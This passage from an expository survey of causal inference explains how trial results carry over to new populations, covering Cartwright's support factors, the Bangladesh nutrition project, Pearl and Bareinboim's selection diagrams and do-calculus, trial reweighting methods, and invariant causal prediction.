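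Cronbach thought policymakers would accept more doubt about a cause. Cook and Shadish report that Eleanor Chelimsky published evidence against this in 1987 for the US federal government, but they thought it might still be true of state and local officials, whose preferences nobody had studied.

### Support factors and causal roles

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has given the most detailed account of what someone needs to know about the new place. A television left on can burn a house down, but only if there is also a wiring fault, something flammable nearby and so on. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, call such conditions support factors. Without them, a cause that works in one place has no effect in another. They write the outcome for person i as

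Y_i = θ(w_i)T_i + Σ_j γ_j x_ij

Here T is 1 if the person gets the treatment and 0 if not, the x's are all the other causes of the outcome, and the γ's are the sizes of their effects. θ(w) is the treatment's effect on a person with support factors w. The average treatment effect is the average of θ(w) over a population, so two populations have the same average effect only if their averages of θ(w) are equal.

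For the training course, schooling is a support factor, since θ is 4 for women with more schooling and 1 for the rest. If another region differs only in its mix of schooling, reweighting by schooling gives the right answer. But suppose the region has the same mix as the 1,000 women, and half its employers, regardless of their staff's schooling, pay on a fixed scale that ignores training. Reweighting then gives 2.5, but the true effect is 1.25. Nobody can detect the error from the trial's data if every employer in the trial rewarded training.

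The structure of a place can also prevent a treatment from playing any causal role there. Pressing the lever on a toaster toasts bread, but pressing a car's accelerator, which is also a lever, doesn't. Paying parents to take their children to a clinic can't improve health where there is no working clinic. In a 2012 book, Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie advise policymakers to ask whether the policy can play the same causal role in the new place and whether the support factors are present there.

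Sometimes the answer to both questions is yes for much of the world. Payments conditional on school attendance work only if parents want money and don't strongly object to schooling, and there are adequate schools nearby. Many countries meet these conditions, which in Deaton and Cartwright's view explains why such payments have worked in so many of them.

### The nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

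Cartwright and Hardie's best-known example is the Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project, a programme for malnourished children that began in southern India in 1980. Health workers weighed children at community centres, gave extra food to those who needed it, and taught mothers how to make better use of the food they had. A World Bank evaluation in 1994 found that malnutrition had fallen at an unprecedented rate in the project areas, mostly because of the project.

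The Bank modelled the Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project, which it approved in 1995, on this success. Local women called community nutrition promoters weighed children under two every month, advised mothers, and gave extra food to malnourished pregnant women and to children who were severely malnourished or growing too slowly. The targets included cutting severe malnutrition by 40% and halving the number of babies with low birth weight.

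The project's own monitoring showed large falls in severe malnutrition, but the World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005) concluded that the project's impact was well below target. Pregnant women gained as much weight as planned, but so did women in the comparison areas. The extra food did improve children's nutrition, especially among the most malnourished. The Bank's assessors rated the outcome "moderately unsatisfactory".

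| What the plan required | What the World Bank's assessors found |
|---|---|
| Mothers bring children for weighing | Promoters weighed over 90% of children at least sometimes |
| Promoters feed the children who qualify | About 70% of eligible children got no extra food |
| Promoters can read a growth chart | None of ten promoters tested recognized a chart of adequate growth |
| Mothers of fed children get advice | Over a third had neither talked to the promoter about nutrition nor attended a meeting on it |
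| Mothers learn from the advice | Women in project areas knew more about nutrition than women elsewhere |
| Women act on what they know | 94% said they knew that pregnant women should avoid hard work, and 53% avoided it |
| Extra food adds to the diet | 32% of women shared theirs, and many of the others ate no more than usual |

Cartwright and Hardie emphasise who controls a family's food. In rural Bangladesh men often do the shopping, and in many households the husband's mother decides who eats what. A mother who knows more about nutrition may therefore be unable to act on what she knows. The assessors made a similar criticism, counting 35 references to mothers in the Bank's appraisal document but only one to husbands and one to mothers-in-law.

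This explanation fits the gap between knowledge and practice, but it can't account for all of the project's disappointing results. The promoters could have misread charts and missed eligible children even if Bangladeshi households had been exactly like those in Tamil Nadu. The gap was the same in the comparison areas, so the project hadn't closed it, but this doesn't show who or what caused it. The Communication Initiative, a network that summarizes development research, describes a later maternal nutrition programme in Bangladesh that involved husbands and mothers-in-law. The programme's researchers reported an impact, but they also credited good services, high coverage and the use of local research, so its success doesn't show how much including the family helped.

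### What randomization guarantees

Deaton and Cartwright's critique is often read as an attack on randomized trials, but they say that they object only to "magical thinking about them". Their argument starts with what a trial measures. In the equation above, the difference between the average outcomes of the treated and control groups is

average effect among the treated + (S̄₁ − S̄₀)

where S̄₁ and S̄₀ are the combined contributions of all the other causes in the two groups. The researcher wants the first term, and the second is error. Random assignment makes the error zero on average over many imaginary repetitions of the lottery. It achieves this without anyone knowing what the other causes are, which is why Deaton and Cartwright call the result remarkable.

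In a single trial the error can be large. If wages have a standard deviation of 6 and a lottery sends 10 of 20 women on the course, the estimated effect will differ from the true effect by more than 2.7 an hour about one time in three. With 600 women, that figure falls to 0.5. Deaton and Cartwright therefore reject the claim, made in a manual from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, that a trial eliminates every other factor that might explain the difference. They argue that randomization instead provides a sound basis for calculating how large the error is likely to be.

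Even that calculation can go wrong if a few people have very large effects, as when a handful of borrowers in a loan scheme build successful businesses. Deaton and Cartwright simulated trials from a population in which the average effect was zero but a few people gained a great deal. Standard tests should have found a significant effect 5% of the time, but they did so 14% of the time with 25 people in each group and 6% with 500. Randomization also can't ensure that researchers treat the two groups alike afterwards. And a trial identifies only the average effect, so it can't show how many people the treatment harmed.

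Finally, the estimate describes only the people in the trial, and the trial's quality is no argument for applying it to anyone else.

### Why repeating a trial may not be enough

Deaton and Cartwright use Bertrand Russell's chicken to argue that repeating a trial does not establish that its result will hold in a new setting. The chicken learns from many mornings that the farmer's arrival means food, until at Christmas he wrings its neck. A randomized trial would also have led the chicken to conclude that his arrival means food, when it needed to know why he was feeding it.

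Bernstein and colleagues are more optimistic about replication, provided that the sites differ. They think researchers can be much more confident in the result if cash payments to poor families do not discourage work in New Jersey and trials in Gary, Denver and Seattle find the same, even though nobody chose the cities at random. The chicken's many observations all came from one farm. Replication helps if the sites vary in the support factors that matter, and choosing such sites requires some idea of which factors those are.

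A programme that gave very poor families livestock, training and other support illustrates both points. It produced lasting gains in trials in Ethiopia, Ghana, India, Pakistan and Peru, but not in Honduras, where the chickens given to families died. Another trial, in southern India, did not reproduce the gains because the control group had access to much the same benefits. Deaton and Cartwright still value these trials for showing that aid can lift some people out of persistent poverty, which many economists had doubted.

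Simple extrapolation means assuming that the effect will be the same elsewhere. The RAND Health Experiment, an American trial of insurance plans, found that medical spending fell by 0.1% to 0.2% for every 1% rise in patients' share of the cost. Policy analysts came to treat this figure as a universal constant, although recent studies have not reproduced it. Scale can also change the effect. If a new way of using fertilizer raises cocoa yields in a trial, the farmers who use it earn more. But if every cocoa farmer adopts it and output rises by 10%, the price might fall by 20%, cutting farmers' incomes by 12%.

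Theory and other data can sometimes turn a trial's result into an estimate of the effect that people want to know. The RAND experiment lowered the price of care for only a few years, so families may have hurried to get treatment while it was cheap. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed how to work out their response to a permanent change. Suppose the trial shows that the temporary price cut adds 10 doctor's visits while it lasts, and later records show that it removes 3 afterwards. If we ignore income effects, the standard theory of consumer choice implies that a future price cut would reduce care today by the same 3 visits, so a permanent cut would add 7.

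### How to check local knowledge

Defenders of randomized trials reply that local knowledge is much harder to check than random assignment. Doctors and officials may present their prejudices as experience. Deaton and Cartwright concede that doctors' "knowledge" can be "anything but", and that patients sometimes do better if their doctors follow the average result. They also accept that randomization helps persuade sceptics who don't share the researcher's beliefs. If the ministry's staff know little about the rural district, the city trial's average may be a better guide than their guesses.

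People can also use local knowledge to excuse a failure afterwards, because almost any programme that disappoints lacked something. In Bangladesh, an analyst could blame mothers-in-law, poor training, missed children or poverty, and the evaluation can't show how much each contributed. Probably nobody would have counted the references to husbands in the appraisal document if the project had succeeded.

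Some people expressed doubts beforehand. A 1985 World Bank study called malnutrition in Bangladesh essentially a problem of poverty and rural employment, and British aid officials wanted to understand its causes better before anyone designed a large project. But these warnings did not single out the control of food within families. The Bank also had local evidence for its position, since even children in the richest fifth of households were poorly nourished, which suggested that income was not the main problem.

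Analysts can make such claims easier to test by listing the support factors before the programme starts, checking whether they are present, and predicting the result. A failed prediction then counts against their account of how the programme works. They can use causal diagrams to state part of that account formally.

Deaton and Cartwright point out that critics of trials can make excuses too, since anyone who dislikes a result can say that random assignment left some important cause unbalanced. Applying a trial's average effect to a new place also assumes something about the support factors there, even if nobody states the assumption. Refusing to use local knowledge doesn't remove that assumption, and the trial doesn't test it.

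Deaton says in his later essay, *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, that supporters and critics of trials have learned from one another, at least to some extent.

### Objections to separating internal from external validity

Hammersley (1991), in *A note on Campbell's distinction between internal and external validity*, calls Campbell's distinction "fundamentally misleading". He argues that it confuses relations between events with relations between variables, and wrongly assumes that researchers can discover a causal relationship without considering whether it applies to other cases. For example, "the course got this woman her promotion" is about events, whereas "courses raise pay" is about variables and already covers more than one case. On this view, a researcher who says that the course caused the rise in pay is also making a claim about what would happen in similar cases.

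Cartwright's account of trials suggests a reply. In *Rigour versus the need for evidential diversity*, she says that a trial's immediate conclusion has the form "The ATE for the study population is φ", where ATE means the average treatment effect. This claim concerns the potential outcomes of the people in the study, so it could be true of the 600 workers even if the course would help nobody else.

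The evidence for the two is harder to separate. To judge whether a lottery happened to put too many future high earners in one group, a researcher needs to know what affects pay, and that knowledge comes from other people and places. Hammersley's objection is therefore more persuasive about how researchers justify causal claims than about what those claims mean.

Deaton and Cartwright avoid the two labels for a different reason. They argue that "external validity" usually means that the same result holds elsewhere, and that a trial can be useful even when its result does not. If every woman in the rural district had little schooling and the support factors were otherwise the same, the course would add 1 an hour there. The trial's average of 3 would not hold in the district, but its separate result for women with little schooling would have predicted the effect correctly.

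## Pearl and Bareinboim's test for carrying over a causal result

Pearl and Bareinboim wanted a systematic way to turn a list of what a programme needs in order to work into a prediction for a new place. They complain that the literature on external validity mostly lists threats, and that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They look instead for "licenses to transport", assumptions that would justify a particular calculation if true. The researcher states these assumptions in a causal diagram. A mechanical procedure then either produces a formula for the effect in the new population or shows that no formula exists.

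### Intervening with the do-operator

A causal diagram stands for a set of equations, one for each variable. Suppose doctors in Los Angeles study a drug, and age affects both who takes it and who recovers:

age = f₁(u₁)

treatment = f₂(age, u₂)

recovery = f₃(treatment, age, u₃)

The u's are unrecorded causes, and the researcher doesn't need to know the functions. The do-operator, written do(x), represents an intervention that sets the treatment to x for everyone. It replaces the second equation with "treatment = x" and leaves the others unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the distribution of outcomes if everyone received x, as in an ideal randomized trial, whereas P(y | x) is the distribution among people who chose x for themselves.

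A drug can help people even when those who take it recover less often than those who don't. Suppose half of a city's residents are young and half are old. Without the drug, 60% of the young and 30% of the old recover. With it, 62% and 40% do. If 20% of the young and 80% of the old choose to take it, 44.4% of takers and 54% of non-takers recover, so the drug looks harmful. But 51% of residents would recover if everyone took it and 45% if nobody did. The true effect is an increase of 6 percentage points, the average of 2 points for the young and 10 for the old.

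Pearl and Bareinboim use "causal effect" to mean the distribution P(y | do(x)). The treatment effect is the difference between the means of this distribution at two values of x.

### What an S-node asserts

Suppose the doctors want to know what the drug would do in New York, where they have patient records but no trial. They draw one causal diagram for both cities and add a square node, labelled S, with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism might differ between them. The result is a selection diagram. (This S marks a difference between populations. It is not the earlier indicator of whether a researcher observes someone's outcome.)

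An arrow from S to age means that whatever determines age may differ between the cities, by any amount and for any reason. The researcher makes a stronger claim by leaving an S-node out. If no S-node points to recovery, the researcher is claiming that people of the same age who get the same treatment and have the same unrecorded traits recover equally often in both cities, and that these traits are equally common in both. Overall recovery rates could still differ, because the cities differ in age.

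An S-node that points only to the treatment does not prevent the trial result from carrying over. It means that people in the two cities differ in how readily they take the drug, and random assignment in the trial removes the influence of that choice.

### Age, a proxy for age, and a biomarker

In Pearl and Bareinboim's first example, the S-node points only to age, which the doctors record as Z. With a star for New York, the transport formula is

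P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The first factor comes from the Los Angeles trial and the second from New York's population records. If New York is 80% old, the effect there is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.084, compared with 0.06 in Los Angeles. This calculation is called standardization, and demographers have used it for over a century. Reweighting the training course's effect by schooling, which changed it from 3 to 2.5, was the same calculation. Pearl and Bareinboim ask when it is valid.

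In the second example, nobody records age, and Z is language skill. Skill has no effect on treatment or recovery, but it is related to age. The doctors see that high skill is more common in New York. Suppose this is because New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, and the two cities have the same mix of ages.

| | Los Angeles | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 50% |
| Young people with high skill | 20% | 70% |
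| Old people with high skill | 80% | 90% |
| Everyone with high skill | 50% | 80% |
| Effect among people with high skill | 0.084 | 0.065 |
| Effect among people with low skill | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| Effect among everyone | 0.060 | 0.060 |

Someone who adjusts for skill as if it were age will calculate 0.8 × 0.084 + 0.2 × 0.036, or about 0.074. The right answer is 0.06, with no adjustment at all:

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

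The adjustment fails because high skill is mostly a sign of old age in Los Angeles but not in New York. The effect among highly skilled people in the trial therefore doesn't apply to highly skilled New Yorkers.

Suppose instead that skill is related to age in the same way in both cities, and New York really is 80% old. The correct effect is then 0.084. The unadjusted figure of 0.06 is too low, and so is the skill-adjusted figure of about 0.069. The doctors can't tell which case holds, because both could have produced the same data on treatment, skill and recovery. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore call transportability a causal notion, not a statistical one.

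In the third example, Z is a biomarker, such as cholesterol, that the drug changes and that in turn affects the disease. The S-node points to the biomarker, because patients in New York may respond to the drug differently. The formula becomes

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

Suppose 70% of untreated patients have a high marker in both cities, and the drug cuts this to 30% in Los Angeles but only to 60% in New York. In the trial, 20% of treated patients with a high marker and 8% of those with a low marker fell ill. Among untreated patients, the figures were 24% and 10%. In New York, the drug should reduce illness from 19.8% to 15.2%, a benefit of 4.6 points, compared with 8.2 in Los Angeles. The formula for age would give treated and untreated patients the same mix of markers, which removes the part of the benefit that works through the marker.

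The third formula also assumes that no unrecorded cause affects both treatment and marker in New York, so that P*(z | x) measures the drug's effect on the marker there. It further assumes that no unrecorded cause affects both marker and illness. Otherwise, patients who reach the same marker level in the two cities may differ in other ways that affect their risk.

### The formal definition and the do-calculus

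Let P and P* be the distributions of the recorded variables in the source and target populations without any intervention, and let I be the results of experiments in the source. A causal effect is transportable if, given the selection diagram, P, P* and I determine its value in the target. This is identification with data from two populations, so any two models that fit the diagram and agree on P, P* and I must also agree on the effect in the target.

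Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect directly transportable if it is the same in both populations and so needs no adjustment. They note that Manski's definition of external validity covers only this case.

To find a formula, they treat the target as the source with S set to a different value, s*, and write the effect there as P(y | do(x), s*). They then rewrite this expression using the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995. Each rule applies only if certain variables are independent according to the diagram:

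1. Drop an observation that carries no further information about the outcome.
2. Replace setting a variable with observing it, if the two would give the same information about the outcome.
3. Drop an intervention that doesn't affect the outcome.

The researcher checks independence by tracing paths through the diagram. Holding a variable fixed usually blocks the paths that run through it, but if two arrows on a path point into the variable, holding it fixed opens that path. For instance, if a college admits people for either talent or wealth, the two become related among its students even if they are unrelated in the population.

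The derivation for age starts by splitting the effect by age group:

P(y | do(x), s*) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*)

Age blocks the only path from S to recovery, so rule 1 removes s* from the first factor. The drug doesn't change anyone's age, so rule 3 removes do(x) from the second, which leaves P*(z). The result carries over once no term contains both a do-operator and S. The researcher can then estimate the terms with a do-operator from the source's experiments and the terms with S from the target's records.

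The formula also shows which measurements are unnecessary. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams, the drug affects w, which affects z, which affects the outcome, and the populations differ in how z responds to w. The formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P(w | do(x)) P*(z | w)

Nobody has to estimate the drug's joint effect on all three variables, and the target study needs to record only w and z.

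### When no formula exists

The smallest diagram that rules out transport has a treatment, an outcome, an unmeasured cause of both, and an S-node that points to the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove this by constructing two models that match on all the data but have different treatment effects in the target population.

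Their models amount to the following example. Half of all people have a certain genetic type. In Los Angeles, people with the type recover only without the drug, and everyone else recovers only with it. Everyone makes the wrong choice, so the city's records show no recoveries, but in a trial there, half of each arm recovers. New Yorkers make the same choices, and all of them recover. The drug may work the other way round in New York, helping people with the type and harming the rest, or everyone there may recover with or without it. If all New Yorkers took the drug, half would recover in the first case and all would in the second. Even with unlimited data from the trial and both cities' records, we could not tell which is true.

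An S-node that points to the outcome does not always prevent transport. If nothing unrecorded affects both treatment and outcome, researchers can estimate the effect from New York's own records, without the trial. Transport can also be impossible when no S-node points to the outcome, because the problem may lie in an earlier variable on the path.

In 2012 Bareinboim and Pearl proved that the three rules are complete, meaning that if no sequence of them leads to a formula for P*(y | do(x)), none exists given the diagram and data. Their 2013 algorithm is also complete, so it finds a formula whenever one exists. It divides the effect into parts and tries to get each one from the source's experiments or the target's records. If both fail, it returns the structure in the diagram that is responsible, called an s-hedge.

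The test uses only assumptions that a diagram can express. A researcher who also assumes, for example, that a drug adds the same amount to everyone's outcome may be able to transport an effect that the test rejects.

### Selected samples and several sources

Pearl and Bareinboim also use diagrams for selection within one population. Here the arrows point into the selection node, because people's characteristics affect whether they enter the sample. In a 2014 paper with the computer scientist Jin Tian, they showed that the relation between covariates and outcome can be recovered from the sample alone if the covariates separate the outcome from the selection node.

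In the wage example, schooling separates work from pay if it is the only link between them. If unrecorded motivation also affects both, schooling no longer separates them and the diagram gives no formula. Heckman's method still gives an answer in that case because it also assumes a particular distribution for the errors.

Sometimes researchers can recover one measure of an effect but not another. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people who took a drug fell ill, and 50 of 1,000 who didn't. A study that includes everyone who fell ill but only a tenth of the healthy would find illness rates of 53% and 34%, instead of 10% and 5%. But the odds ratio, the odds of illness among takers divided by the odds among the rest, is about 2.1 in both the sample and the population. Bareinboim and Pearl report a complete test for when such a ratio is recoverable.

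Several studies together can also answer a question that none of them could answer alone. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, give an example in which a drug affects survival only through a biomarker. City A resembles the target in how the drug changes the marker, and city B resembles it in how the marker affects survival. The formula uses one experiment from each:

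P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_A(z | do(x)) P_B(y | do(z))

Suppose the drug reduces the share of patients with high blood pressure from 60% to 30% in city A. In city B, researchers control blood pressure directly and find that the risk of stroke is 10% if it is high and 4% if it is not. The drug should therefore cut the risk of stroke in the target city from 7.6% to 5.8%. This calculation requires an experiment on blood pressure in city B, which may be much harder to run than a drug trial. Pearl and Bareinboim provide a complete algorithm for any number of sources, as they do for two populations.

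### Reweighting a trial without a diagram

Many biostatisticians derive the first formula using potential outcomes. They assume that Rubin's ignorability condition holds for trial participation and that every kind of person in the target population had some chance of taking part.

In the age example, suppose a researcher pools 1,000 trial participants, half of them old, with 1,000 New Yorkers, of whom 800 are old. Each trial participant's weight is the odds of being in the New York group given age, which is 200/500 = 0.4 for the young and 800/500 = 1.6 for the old. The weighted effect is again 0.084.

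Stephen Cole and Elizabeth Stuart applied this idea in 2010 to ACTG 320, an HIV trial that enrolled 1,156 American adults in 1996. The trial assigned 577 to a combination that included a protease inhibitor, then a new type of drug, and 579 to an older, largely ineffective combination. Over a year, the new combination roughly halved the rate of AIDS or death, with a hazard ratio of 0.51 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.77). A hazard ratio compares event rates in two groups, and 1 means no difference.

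The target population was people in the US infected in 2006, as estimated by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They were younger than the trial's participants, and more of them were Black. After weighting by age, sex and race, Cole and Stuart estimated a ratio of 0.57 (0.33 to 1.00), about 12% weaker than the trial's result. The drugs still appeared to work, but the interval now reached 1.00, which means no effect.

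The weights could not correct for disease stage because the trial had no early-stage patients to give more weight to. It admitted only people whose immune systems were already badly damaged, whereas most newly infected people were at an earlier stage. A selection diagram would mark this difference with an S-node pointing to disease stage.

Statisticians later developed more ways to estimate the effect in the target population. In 2011, Stuart and colleagues used propensity scores, here the estimated probabilities of joining a trial, to judge how far participants differ from that population. Issa Dahabreh and colleagues later worked out three approaches. A researcher can weight the participants, or fit a model of outcomes in the trial and use it to predict outcomes in the target population. The third approach combines the two, using weighted prediction errors from the trial to correct the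 model's predictions. It is doubly robust, meaning that in large samples it gives the right answer if either the model of participation or the model of outcomes is correct.

Doubly robust estimators still have trouble if the trial contains few people like those in the target population. The method in *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* predicts outcomes from the covariates and a separate smooth curve in the probability of joining the trial. The curve continues as a straight line where the trial has no data. When the method was used to extend a trial of depression care for 150 heart patients to two groups of patients in a national database of health records, the estimated benefit was larger in both groups than in the trial. The method did better than its competitors in simulations, but these can't show whether a straight line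 is right for these patients.

All these estimators adjust for characteristics that people had before treatment. Selection diagrams also cover differences that arise afterwards, as in the biomarker example.

### Knowing where to draw the S-nodes

A researcher has to know how the populations differ before a selection diagram can help. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this takes more knowledge than drawing a diagram of one population. In the earlier example of a region where half the employers pay on a fixed scale, an S-node should point to pay. An analyst who doesn't know about the pay scales will leave out the S-node, and the procedure will return 2.5 instead of the true 1.25 without any warning.

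Pearl and Bareinboim reply that everyone who generalizes a result has to judge where the populations differ, and that a diagram makes those judgements visible. A critic can point to a missing S-node and say why it belongs there. This makes disagreements easier to locate, but doesn't make the original judgement more likely to be right. The analyst still needs the local knowledge that Cartwright describes.

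A researcher with records from both cities can sometimes test the diagram. If the cities differ only in age, people of the same age who chose the same treatment should recover equally often in both. A clear difference would show that the diagram is wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since several differences might cancel out. Bareinboim and Pearl suggest that algorithms that infer causal diagrams from data may help when knowledge is lacking, but the example of language skill shows that the same data can fit two diagrams that require different formulas.

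### Populations that are only roughly alike

Leaving out an S-node means assuming that a mechanism is exactly the same in both populations, which is rarely true of people in two cities. Suppose the drug's effect on old New Yorkers is 0.09 instead of 0.10. The true effect in New York is then 0.076, and the formula's answer of 0.084 is close enough for most purposes. But because the diagram can't show that a difference is small, a researcher who acknowledged this one would have to draw an S-node pointing to recovery, and the procedure might then rule out transport altogether.

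Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst-case analysis, in which any variable might change the effect of any other, and say that further assumptions can allow more effects to be transported. One such assumption is that treatment effects are equal across populations among people with the same covariates, even if their outcomes differ. Ung, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare it with the stronger assumption that these people have equal average outcomes across populations, in *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure*.

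Their application combines two trials of treatments for psoriasis, a skin disease, to estimate how etanercept compares with a placebo. One trial compared etanercept with ustekinumab, and the other compared ustekinumab with a placebo. Suppose, using invented figures, that after adjustment for covariates, 55% of patients improved on etanercept and 70% on ustekinumab in the first trial, and 65% improved on ustekinumab and 5% on the placebo in the second. If average outcomes are equal across trials, the benefit of etanercept is 55 − 5 = 50 percentage points. If only effects are equal, the researcher has to compare the two through ustekinumab, which beat the placebo by 60 points and etanercept by 15, so etanercept's benefit is 60 − 15 = 45 points.

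Equal effects is the weaker assumption, but whether it holds depends on the scale used to measure the effect. If a drug cuts a risk from 10% to 5% in a trial, and the untreated risk in the target population is 20%, an equal difference implies a treated risk of 15% and an equal ratio implies 10%. They can't both be true, so the researcher has to choose between them.

### Unrecorded traits and trial conditions

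Even if every mechanism is the same, an unrecorded trait that changes the treatment's effect may be more common in the target population. Researchers can't test for this with covariates alone, but they can calculate how much it would matter. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) covers traits recorded in the trial but not in the target's data. If the doctors knew only that between 60% and 90% of New Yorkers were old, they could calculate that the effect there was between 0.068 and 0.092.

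Traits that neither source recorded are harder to handle. Researchers can widen Manski's bounds step by step, or compare such a trait with recorded covariates, as Asiaee and colleagues do. They measure a trait's strength as the share of the remaining variation in the treatment's effect that it explains, multiplied by the share it explains of the remaining variation in who joined the trial. In their illustration, a trait would need a product of 0.04 to reverse the sign of the effect, while age, the strongest recorded covariate, has a product of 0.02. In simulations without sampling error, their range missed the true effect whenever the researcher assumed too weak a trait.

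Taking part in a trial may also change how people behave. *Transporting results from a trial to an external target population* (Ross, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) examines a trial of two medications for opioid addiction, extended-release naltrexone and buprenorphine-naloxone. The trial paid its 570 participants for their time and gave them frequent contact with staff. Within three weeks, 66% of those assigned to naltrexone and 94% of those assigned to buprenorphine had started their medication. In another trial, the shares were 47% and 73%.

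Starting the medication lies on the path from treatment to relapse, like the biomarker, so the third formula would apply. But the target data, covering 409,293 admissions to American detoxification facilities, didn't record who started which medication. Ross and colleagues therefore assumed a ratio δ between the chance of starting in ordinary care and in the trial. If m is the chance in the trial, the risk of relapse for patients with given covariates is

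mδ × (risk if they start) + (1 − mδ) × (risk if they don't)

In the trial, the risk of relapse was 9.7 percentage points higher with naltrexone than with buprenorphine. Adjusting only for patients' characteristics raised this difference to 31.0 points in the target population. If δ was one half for both medications, the difference was 34.1 points. The conclusion that buprenorphine prevents more relapses therefore still holds if fewer patients start treatment in ordinary care. The size of the difference is much less certain. The 95% interval for the 31.0-point estimate ran from 0.4 to 61.5, and most of the increase came from adjusting for characteristics such as education and employment.

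## Learning what stays the same across environments

Since 2012, some machine-learning researchers and statisticians have tried to learn from data part of the knowledge that a selection diagram requires. They look for relations that hold across several environments, such as cities or laboratory conditions. Most want to predict an outcome in a new environment, whereas Pearl and Bareinboim mainly want to calculate what an intervention would do there.

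### Predicting effects from causes, and causes from effects

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, consider one cause and one effect, with no hidden factor that influences both. They assume that the mechanism that turns the cause into the effect is independent of how common each value of the cause is, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other.

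Causal prediction predicts an effect from its cause, such as pay from schooling. If a new city has a different mix of schooling, the assumption about mechanisms gives a reason to expect covariate shift, meaning that pay at each level of schooling stays the same even though the mix has changed.

In anticausal prediction, the input is an effect of what is being predicted. For example, a writer's choice of digit causes the image from which a program has to recognize it, and a disease causes the symptoms from which a doctor diagnoses it. Suppose 90% of people with a disease cough, and 10% of people without it do. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, 90% of those who cough have it. In a clinic where a tenth of the patients have it, only 50% of those who cough do. The disease causes coughing equally often in both clinics, but the probability of disease given a cough, which a classifier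 learns, is different. Reweighting patients by whether they cough would not help. A doctor who knows how common the disease is in the new clinic can use Bayes' rule to get the right probability, because the 90% and 10% rates still hold.

*Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), which looks back on this work, reports that many classifiers seemed to solve anticausal problems. Assuming covariate shift by default is therefore risky.

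Schölkopf and colleagues also derived a testable prediction about semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to the training data. If the input is the cause, its distribution contains no information about the mechanism, so the extra inputs should not help. If the input is the effect, they may help. The researchers tested this by sorting published results by causal direction. The extra inputs reduced the error in all seven anticausal regression datasets (p = 0.016, the lowest value possible in this test with seven datasets), but usually brought little improvement in the nine causal datasets (p = 0.65). The evidence is modest, because the researchers sorted the datasets by their own judgement, and failing to find an effect in nine datasets doesn't show that there is none.

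### Invariant causal prediction

With data from several environments, a researcher may not need to know the causal direction beforehand. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a property of direct causes. If a model includes all the direct causes of an outcome, its relation to the outcome is the same in every environment, provided that no environment changes how the outcome itself comes about. In the linear case, for every environment e,

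Y^e = μ + X^e γ + ε^e

where the coefficients γ and the distribution of the error ε don't depend on e, and the error is independent of the direct causes. In a selection diagram, this is the claim that no S-node points to the outcome.

The method, invariant causal prediction, has two steps:

1. For every possible set of covariates, test whether the set predicts the outcome in the same way in all environments. A fast version fits one regression to all the data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.
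2. Report the covariates that appear in every set that passed.

Suppose schooling raises pay, and pay affects how often people travel by train. In city A well-paid people take the train, and in city B they drive. Residents of city B also have more schooling.

| Covariates used to predict pay | Same relation in both cities? |
|---|---|
| None | No, average pay is higher in city B |
| Schooling | Yes |
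| Train travel | No |
| Schooling and train travel | No |

Only the set with schooling passes, so the method identifies schooling as a cause of pay. But if the cities had the same mix of schooling, pay would have the same distribution in both, and the empty set would pass as well. The two sets share no variables, so the method would identify no causes.

With probability at least 1 − α, where α is the significance level of the tests, the reported covariates are all true direct causes. This holds because the true set of causes passes its own test with at least that probability, and the method reports only covariates that appear in every set that passes. The method isn't guaranteed to find all the causes. With one environment it reports none, and each new environment can only add to the causes it could find with unlimited data.

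Peters and colleagues prove that in linear models with normal errors, unlimited data are enough to identify every direct cause if, for each covariate, at least one environment disturbs that covariate alone. Sometimes a single intervention is enough, if it acts on the right cause. Intervening on an effect of the outcome, such as train travel, only rules out that variable as a direct cause.

If an environment changes the outcome's mechanism, for instance because employers in city B use a fixed pay scale that ignores schooling, usually every set fails and the method reports no causes. A set that includes a non-cause could still pass, but Peters and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, the method would report only direct or indirect causes.

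The researchers tested the method on yeast, using the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of normal yeast and in 1,479 strains that each had a different gene deleted. They treated normal yeast as one environment and the deletion strains as the other. When judging whether one gene affected another, they left out the strain missing the first gene, then used that strain to check the answer. They counted a predicted effect as correct if the deletion pushed the second gene's activity into the most extreme 1% at either end of its normal range.

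The method reported eight pairs that could be checked, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time and would get five or more of eight right less than once in a thousand tries. Four other methods each got one or two of their eight top-ranked pairs right. With a different way of preselecting genes, five of eight pairs were correct, and with a looser check on how well the model fitted, nine of 21 were. These results are far better than chance, but the method found very few of the real effects, which by the same criterion numbered several hundred thousand among roughly nine million possible pairs.

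Environments can also come from observational data. Peters and colleagues split 4,739 American pupils by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college, and asked what determines who gets a degree. Of 8,192 sets of covariates, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only two covariates had effects that were clearly different from zero. A high test score raised the chance of getting a degree, and having a father without a degree lowered it. Researchers can check a predicted gene effect by deleting the gene, but they have no comparable experiment for this result.

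### Keeping any stable predictor, causal or not

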